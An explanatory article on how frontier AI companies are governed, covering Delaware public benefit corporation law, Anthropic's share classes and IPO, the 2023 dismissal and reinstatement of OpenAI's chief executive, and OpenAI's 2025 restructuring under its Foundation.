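# Board structure and governance of frontier AI companies with very large user bases

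## What a company board does, and what scale changes

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Google has a laboratory called Google DeepMind. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and builds AI into them, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Several of these companies serve hundreds of millions of people or more, and investors value them or their parents at several hundred billion to several trillion dollars. Each company, or its parent, has a board of directors, which legally oversees the company and appoints and dismisses its chief executive.

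Corporate governance is the set of rules, partly public law and partly private contract, that determines who sits on a board and what the board can do. At AI companies, disputes tend to be about who chooses the directors, who can stop a product, who can remove the overseers, and who can sue when a company drifts from a public mission it has promised to pursue. These disputes all start from ordinary company law, which treats a firm of ten people much like one with a billion users.

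### Shareholders, directors and managers

Most big American corporations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their internal affairs wherever their offices are. Shareholders elect the directors, usually once a year, and vote on a few fundamental matters such as a merger or a change to the company's charter (its founding legal document), but they cannot give the chief executive orders. The directors hold the legal power to run the company, but they meet only every month or two and delegate nearly all of that power. They still choose the chief executive, set that person's pay, and approve the budget, the issue of new shares and the largest contracts.

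Managers decide the rest, which ordinarily includes whether to release a product. A board may reserve that decision for itself or give it to a committee, but general company law does not require it to. So each company's own documents determine whether anyone above the chief executive routinely reviews the launch of an AI model.

Directors owe the company and its owners a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves before making decisions and must not use their position for private gain. When shareholders sue over a decision, a Delaware judge presumes that the directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake in the outcome. This presumption is known as the business judgement rule, and unless the shareholders can rebut it, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. Defenders of the rule usually argue that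 courts see only the decisions that went badly, and see them with hindsight, and that directors would stop taking risks if they had to pay for honest mistakes. Under the rule, an AI company's board gets the same protection whether it spends heavily on safety or very little, provided that it informed itself adequately before deciding. If directors have a conflict of interest, they can lose this protection and may have to prove that the terms were fair.

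A board can also fail by never making a decision. Directors' fiduciary duty includes a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to respond to warnings. Delaware courts look for bad faith, not just carelessness, and dismiss most claims that directors breached this duty. Shareholders usually bring these claims as derivative suits, which are lawsuits in the company's name, commonly against its own directors. Any money recovered goes to the company, so injured users have to sue separately for compensation, as customers or victims.

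### Votes and share classes

A company can create several share classes, which are types of stock with different voting and economic rights. Anthropic has five, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells stock to the public. Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares carry the same economic rights, but a Class A share has one vote and a Class N share has almost none. A trust and the seven co-founders keep most of the control through other classes, which carry votes but no economic rights.

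The more common arrangement is dual-class stock, in which a company has two or more classes of shares with different votes per share, usually giving founders a larger share of the votes than of the ownership. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, while owning 10% of the company. Founders say this protects long projects from impatient shareholders. Investors who dislike it answer that nobody can remove a founder who turns out to be wrong. The evidence on how such companies perform is mixed.

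Stock exchanges normally require a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, meaning they have no job at the company and no material financial tie to it beyond board pay and shares. A controlled company, in which a single holder or group elects most directors, can claim an exemption from some independence rules but must still have an independent audit committee. Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company because its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The exemption applies equally to a founder who holds that power for private reasons and to trustees with no financial stake.

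### The start-up board

The baseline for a smaller technology company is the board of a start-up funded by venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies and expect many of them to fail. These boards often have about five seats, typically two for the founders, two for the main investors and one for an independent director whom both sides accept. Neither side can outvote the other without the independent director's vote, so the choice of that person matters a great deal.

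Investors also hold vetoes through contract and charter terms rather than board votes. The company typically cannot sell itself, issue shares that rank ahead of theirs, enlarge the board or borrow above an agreed sum without their consent. These vetoes protect investors financially but do not cover the product's effects on its users, whom nobody represents when the terms are negotiated.

This is mostly tolerable for a company with fifty staff. A dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere, consumer law deals with injuries, and a director who wants to know whether the product works can ask the engineers directly. Founders and investors each complain that the independent director can side with the other in a dispute over whether a founder stays. But the people with the most to lose generally have a board seat, a contract, or an easy way to leave.

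### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to widen the board's concerns. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware created the form on 1 August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*). The law firm Akin Gump's memorandum *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) contrasts this balancing duty with directors' traditional duty to maximise value for stockholders. In practice the difference is a little smaller than that suggests, because the business judgement rule already lets an ordinary board spend money on safety if it can connect the spending to the company's long-run interest. The board of a public benefit corporation can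 spend money on safety without showing that connection.

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law assigns no weights to these three considerations. A board might have to choose between releasing a model now and holding it for three months of further testing, which would cost $5 billion in sales. Either choice would satisfy the duty if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not do something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

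The form therefore permits directors to pursue public goals much more than it requires them to. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* describes it similarly, as freeing directors to pursue those goals even where profits suffer. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told the newspaper that the form is "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with aims beyond shareholder gains. It is durable in that a well-meaning board can rely on it, but it does little to restrain a board that has stopped caring about the mission.

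This is because Delaware law limits directors' liability. Directors owe no duty to members of the public based on an interest in the stated benefit, so users cannot sue them for neglecting it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board balances competing interests, unless it would in an ordinary company. If there is no conflict, failing to balance those interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the two Delaware provisions that let a company excuse its directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs. Unless the company's charter sets stricter terms, directors who get the balance wrong will rarely pay damages themselves, and a successful plaintiff could realistically hope only for a court order.

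The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include the objectives and standards the board chose and factual information on the results. The company doesn't have to publish the report or measure its results against a third party's standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue can enforce the balancing duty. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% of the outstanding shares and shares with a market value of $2 million.

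For a private company worth $850 billion, the 2% stake required to sue is $17 billion of stock, if all shares are treated as equally valuable. Plaintiffs may pool their holdings, but it would take 1,700 employees with $10 million each to reach that amount. For a listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is less than 2%, so the threshold stays at $2 million however large the company grows. Anthropic (2026) reported the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of stock to the public) closed in November. At that price, 24,097 shares are enough to sue. Six months earlier, when a private funding round valued the company at $965 billion, the same right required a stake of about $19.3 billion.

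An ownership threshold keeps people from buying a single share in order to harass a board with suits. It has little other effect in a private start-up worth $50 million, where 2% is $1 million and any early investor will hold that much. In a private company worth hundreds of billions, the same percentage leaves enforcement of the mission to a few very large holders. Going public lets pension funds, charities and quite a few employees meet the threshold, although critics of AI companies often fear that it means giving in to the stock market. Courts would still apply the deferential test to these shareholders' claims.

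### What changes with size

The companies' valuations change quickly and depend on which shares one counts. Anthropic's stock closed its first day of trading at $97.17. At that price, Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a figure about a quarter lower. These valuations imply some 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, respectively. The larger count is probably "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares promised but not yet issued. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) used that basis for the offering price, and cited a BBC comparison that placed Meta slightly higher. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, put the company's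 value at $1.6 trillion by the end of the week.

OpenAI remains private. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026), or $840 billion after it, with more investors expected. By July, private trades in its shares implied a valuation of $908 billion (Dina, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, 2026). The most recent user count, which DoNews relayed from Bloomberg in December, is more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

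| Company | Users | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | More than 1.2 billion a week (ChatGPT, December 2026) | $840 billion (February 2026 round); $908 billion (private trades, July 2026) |
| Anthropic | More than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in a year (September 2026) | About $1.6 trillion (November 2026) |
| Google | Billions, across Search, YouTube and Android | Parent company Alphabet: above $1 trillion |
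| Meta | More than 3 billion a day, across its apps | Somewhat above $1.5 trillion (November 2026) |
| xAI | Hundreds of millions a month, across Grok and the social network X | Parent company SpaceX: about $1.95 trillion (November 2026) |

The figures in the user column don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, and Rijo's figure for it counts paying customers, each of which may have thousands of staff using Claude. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI are order-of-magnitude estimates for whole services, and many people who use those services never use the AI in them.

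Even so, scale changes what a board has to worry about. Of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a little over 100 million pay. The other 1.1 billion are not customers in the ordinary sense, and hardly any are shareholders with a vote. Rare problems also affect many more people. If a chatbot fault seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a start-up with 50,000 users would have five people harmed, and someone there would probably know who they were. At ChatGPT's size, the fault would harm 120,000 people, and the directors could find out about them only through a reporting system built for that purpose. The service also grew by about 300 million weekly users between February and December 2026, so a board that reviewed such a system once a year would be doing so for a different population each time.

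Carmakers, banks and drug companies also harm people who own no shares, but regulators and courts do much of the work of preventing it, so nobody expects their boards to do it alone. The case for asking more of an AI company's board rests on the claim that outside constraints are still weak. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman write that Anthropic's founders, whom they advised as outside lawyers, believed AI developers did not yet face the laws and norms that limit other powerful technologies. The old objection to giving directors public duties is that a board answerable to everybody can excuse any decision by pointing to somebody who gained from it, whereas profit can at least be measured. This objection is strong against Delaware's balancing duty, which doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, but weaker against a specific power such as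 a right to halt a release.

Scale also changes who invests. A start-up's investors are usually funds that want the shares to rise, but frontier AI requires more money than most funds can provide, so companies that sell chips and computing power have invested too. Of OpenAI's $110 billion, $50 billion was to come from Amazon, along with a partnership, and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, along with a supply of computing capacity. Microsoft held around 27% of OpenAI in November 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A shareholder that is also a supplier earns something from every extra data centre, even one that is a bad investment for OpenAI. If the February money arrives in full, Amazon and Nvidia will each own more than 2% of OpenAI, as Microsoft already does, so several of the few shareholders able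 to sue its directors over the public mission will be companies that sell to it.

Anthropic has dealt with part of this by giving its strategic business partners mainly non-voting Class N shares. That keeps suppliers out of board elections, but the company still has to pay them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a commentator on AI, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion raised from investors up to then. A board that halts a major product also halts some of the revenue that pays for those commitments. The harm would depend on how freely the company could cancel or resell the capacity, but it would be far greater than what a start-up faces when it delays a launch by a quarter.

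Staff also have a great deal at stake. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That implies a total of $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion each, of which they would keep about $4 billion. Under the Delaware rule on stock ownership, a director with a holding of that size can still count as disinterested when the board weighs profit against the public interest. Other employees hold shares worth fortunes on paper, and a listing is one way to let them sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Employees have earned this money, and many took a risk by joining early. They are also the people most likely to notice a dangerous model first, and a board that wants to hear from them has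 to account for the fact that giving a warning may be against their own interests. If they disagree strongly enough with the board, they can leave for a competitor, which is a serious threat in a business that depends on a few hundred researchers.

Scale also draws government attention that a start-up with a five-seat board would not get. When OpenAI planned to restructure, the attorneys general of Delaware and California challenged the terms in court papers. Delaware hired a New York law firm and an investment bank to help it negotiate. OpenAI changed its plan, and the two states obtained a right to advance notice of significant changes in governance. A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. OpenAI's size drew the officials' attention, but their legal authority came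 from its origin as a nonprofit, because state attorneys general supervise charities. They do not have that authority over Anthropic or Meta, which began as businesses.

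## OpenAI's board dismisses and reinstates its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's origin as a nonprofit also explains why four directors could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without asking investors. Five days later, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors were leaving the board. Much of the debate about whether any board can control a frontier AI company draws on this episode, and people still disagree about why the dismissal was reversed.

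### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that ran on donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they moved most employees into a new company that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

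A cap at that level matters only if the company succeeds on an enormous scale. Until then, investors gain from each extra dollar of profit much as they would at any other company. The cap determined who would get the largest windfalls, but it did little to weaken investors' and staff's interest in growth.

The main protection for OpenAI's mission was the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company and had no duty to earn money for its investors. The board's task was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The company's operating agreement, quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, put this mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI advised every investor to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and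 Ben & Jerry's Risk*). By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the company, but it had no seat on the board.

A majority of OpenAI's directors could add or remove a board member, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis. In March 2019 the board had eight members, five of them from outside the company. By November 2023 it had six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. None of these three held equity in OpenAI. They needed an insider's vote to form a majority and dismiss Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

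### From 17 to 22 November

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, with screenshots as evidence. He sent it only to the independent directors, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. At noon on Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman was not on the call.

OpenAI (2023) then said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave the public no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and said that Brockman would step down as chair but keep his job. Brockman resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left within hours, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

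Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. It said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI, but it privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. OpenAI's senior managers also negotiated with the board for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty "to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. The board also explored a merger with Anthropic, which did not go ahead. Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to Sutskever's testimony in Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

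On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff the directors called Altman's removal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, along with colleagues from OpenAI. Microsoft assured all of OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them.

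By Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Many of the signatories also had a good deal of money at stake. Employees had had few chances to sell their shares, and OpenAI had been preparing a deal that would let them sell to outside investors. After the dismissal, investors were pulling out of such sales and considering valuing the company's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, closing in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

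On 22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### What the directors objected to

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, though not the full report. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concern about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Many reports at the time had blamed a dispute over safety, in which cautious directors tried to slow a chief executive who was in a hurry to sell products. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its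 discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (quoted in *OpenAI 2024-2025*, 2026). They also found that the directors had acted in haste, without warning the company's main partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

Outsiders cannot check these conclusions against the evidence, and the directors who commissioned the review got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. Still, the ousted directors largely agree with the review's main conclusion. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board and accused Altman of withholding information from it for years. According to Fortune (2023), she had earlier said that the goal was to "strengthen OpenAI" and accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get Altman back.

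Witnesses gave more detail under oath in May 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). McCauley described resistance to oversight and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that the memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected this portrayal, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Associated Press, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout*, 2026).

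A dispute about candour overlaps with one about safety. Part-time directors know about a model's risks mostly from what managers tell them, so a board that can't trust its chief executive can't oversee safety either. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. WilmerHale also accepted that the board had the right to act. People still disagree about why the directors lost their seats for using that right.

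### Control over a company that can walk out

The usual explanation is that the directors had legal control of a company whose most valuable parts could leave. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A frontier AI company depends on researchers, computing power and new investment, none of which its board can compel anyone to provide.
2. The people and firms that provide them can quickly take them elsewhere.
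3. Those people and firms profit from the company's growth, so they have a reason to leave, or to threaten to, when the board puts that growth at risk.
4. A board that pursues its mission through the company can achieve little once they have gone.
5. So the board can use its legal powers only in ways that staff, investors and suppliers will tolerate.

Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut it off from its servers (*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*). Leaving was unusually easy for employees that week. Quitting in protest normally means losing a salary and a team, but Microsoft was offering to hire the whole team at once, so nobody had to leave first. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed: "It all just doesn't disappear" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI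 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

Microsoft's offer also gave the director who was willing to see the company destroyed a reason to settle, even if that director cared only about safety. The board had no duty to investors, so it could have defied the staff's threat to leave if OpenAI's collapse would have stopped its research. But the same people would have continued much the same work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders.

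The claim about motives is harder to establish. Employees may have wanted their chief executive back because of the pending share sale, but also out of loyalty, anger at being told nothing, or fear for their jobs. Sutskever later testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Because the directors gave way before employees had to act on their threat to leave, nobody knows how many of the 700 would have gone, or whether Microsoft would have matched the value of their shares.

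In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita draws five lessons from the episode. The first is that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain "the power of both investors and executives" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). Another is that even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive, because the company needs so much cash. Tallarita accepts that someone might design a watertight structure, but thinks nobody has so far.

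Tallarita takes the name for this process, "amoral drift", from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about listed companies. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution but sells anyway, knowing that one holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who foresee such a bid start polluting first to keep their seats, so the company can end up polluting more even if nobody wants it to.

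OpenAI's investors could not sell the company without the board's consent or vote the directors out, so this mechanism did not apply to it directly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the theory by attributing the pressure to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. On this view, OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders, who were already weak, and then given equity to those who could shut it down. The chapter considers paying staff partly in shares that depend on meeting safety goals. This would weaken the profit incentive, but someone would have to measure safety, and researchers would probably not wait decades to learn whether their shares had paid off.

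### Whether the board simply handled it badly

Critics of the directors reply that the board had all the power it needed and used it incompetently. In *OpenAI*, Wade and Bach (2023) collected some early verdicts from online forums, including "embarrassingly inept". Nadella told the jury that it was "amateur city" and that, even after speaking to directors, he had never received "a specific answer" about why they dismissed Altman (Financial Times, *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*).

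The directors had a 52-page memo but gave staff and the public a single vague reason. They surprised the company's largest investor, which was also its main supplier of computing. They announced that Brockman would stay without securing his agreement, and within three days Murati, their first choice of successor, had signed a letter demanding that they resign. Murati later testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was one of two of the company's most senior people who shared the board's complaint about Altman but ended up opposing the board. If the board had prepared them both, and had an agreed successor and a documented explanation ready on the first morning, it would have faced a different letter, or perhaps none.

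The directors' defenders can answer that preparation would have been risky too, because telling Microsoft or senior staff in advance might have given Altman time to organise. McCauley testified that, after the dismissal, directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". Some evidence may also have come from people who feared being identified.

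The criticism is right about the board's conduct, but it doesn't refute the argument about exit. Better preparation would have worked by persuading employees and Microsoft not to leave, so their consent mattered as much as the four directors' votes. An ordinary board also has to keep its staff, but when it dismisses a chief executive, it can often count on large shareholders who want the company to survive the change. OpenAI's directors had no such allies, because the company's structure was designed so that they didn't have to please any investor.

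### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, find only one precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in place to protect the brand's social mission. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever appointed the other two. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

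Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of the company that made and sold the ice cream in Israel, because it also sold in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Customers boycotted, the licensee sued, and at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period, and Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Part of the fall was due to disappointing results that Unilever published at about the same time.

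Ben & Jerry's directors did not get what they wanted either. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory indefinitely. Fried and Reiter call this combination of harm to investors and harm to the board's own mission "Ben & Jerry's risk". They see it again at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded researchers eventually left. They think it could happen again because the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors after the 2025 restructuring. Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes.

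The analogy holds for the directors' position but is weaker on the harm. In both companies, a self-selecting group that investors could not vote out had the power to overrule them, and it misjudged what the other side would do. But Unilever's shareholders lost money, whereas OpenAI's investors had a difficult week and then saw the valuation nearly triple. It is also hard to show that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe. One former employee told Fortune (2024) that staff who focused on the dangers of advanced AI were "increasingly marginalized" after the board changed, but that might have happened even if the directors had done nothing.

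The analogy with Ben & Jerry's is limited because the two boards lost in different ways. Unilever owned the ice cream business and used its legal rights to go around the directors. OpenAI's investors had almost no such rights and relied on the threat that employees would leave. Unlike employees, factories and trademarks cannot leave a company. This may be why the Ben & Jerry's board, with much weaker formal powers, fought its owner for more than four years, while OpenAI's board, with full control, lasted less than a week. The contrast somewhat supports the argument about exit.

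The Ben & Jerry's case gives less support to those who blame poor preparation. Its directors passed their first resolution a year before the announcement, stated their reason publicly and gave the licensee more than a year's notice, but they still lost. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) concludes that such a board has too little protection against its parent, the opposite of Fried and Reiter's conclusion. Later events partly support this. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company in 2025, and the new parent imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. By early 2026 only the parent's two appointees were left on the board, and the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

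Fried and Reiter accept that AI could seriously threaten humanity, so a board that costs investors money might still be worth having, but they doubt that many companies will choose one. Sutskever and Murati have each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI, and neither gave it a board of this kind, according to Gioino.

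## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation that appoints the company's directors

The nonprofit whose directors dismissed Altman in 2023 still controls OpenAI, but by different means and over fewer decisions. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control by turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that ran its own affairs, and the nonprofit into a charity for health care, education and science. OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring under which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

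### Who owns the company and who controls it

When the restructuring was completed, the Foundation held 26% of the company's equity, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All of them own ordinary stock with uncapped returns, so the Foundation lost its right to all profit above the old caps. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presented the exchange as a gain, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Outsiders can't tell whether 26% was fair compensation for the lost right, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out.

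The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then. If it buys none of the $110 billion of new shares that OpenAI announced in February 2026, its 26% of a company worth $730 billion becomes about 22.6% of one worth $840 billion. The holding is worth about $190 billion in both cases.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later, which pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution when it decides whether a model is safe to release. The concern seems overstated for any single release. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 17% a year, and the payout depends on the price in 2040, so a delay of a few months in 2026 would hardly affect it. The warrant could matter more if the Foundation ever had to consider whether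 OpenAI should stop competing to build AGI. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it.

The Foundation's control does not depend on how much of the company it owns. It comes from a special class of shares called Class N common stock. (Anthropic's Class N shares have almost no votes, so the shared name is misleading.) While the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI also lists six things the company needs the Foundation's written approval to do:

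- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the part of its charter that states its mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

Other shareholders can remove a director, although they cannot appoint one. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, though the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against a removal, the rest would need about 90% of the remaining votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. The Foundation would then fill the empty seat. Investors still have more power over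 the board than in 2023, when they could only threaten to leave or sue. A director who expects shareholders to remove them for being too cautious may also become less cautious beforehand, and nobody outside the boardroom would see that happen.

Microsoft cannot appoint a director, and its most valuable rights are contractual. Before the restructuring, its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided that AGI should not be sold at all. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the Foundation has no special right to govern it beyond its powers over directors and safety.

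### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

California signed its memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection with nearly the same terms the next day. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could negotiate the terms because under state law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

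The most important term changes the balancing duty that public benefit corporations normally have. On "safety and security issues", the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". For example, if three more months of testing would cost $5 billion in sales, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could count that loss as a reason to release sooner, but OpenAI's directors could not if the choice was a safety issue.

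OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety issue. Lobbying against an AI law probably falls outside the rule, even though it could affect safety a great deal. The rule also does not always favour caution. A director could sincerely believe that an early release serves the mission, because the $5 billion would pay for safety research or because a delay would help a less careful competitor. A director who has the motive the rule forbids can usually use the mission to justify the same decision.

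The states also required that the Safety and Security Committee remain a committee of the Foundation's board, and that the company sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model satisfies OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and board committees as an observer and receives the same information as the directors.

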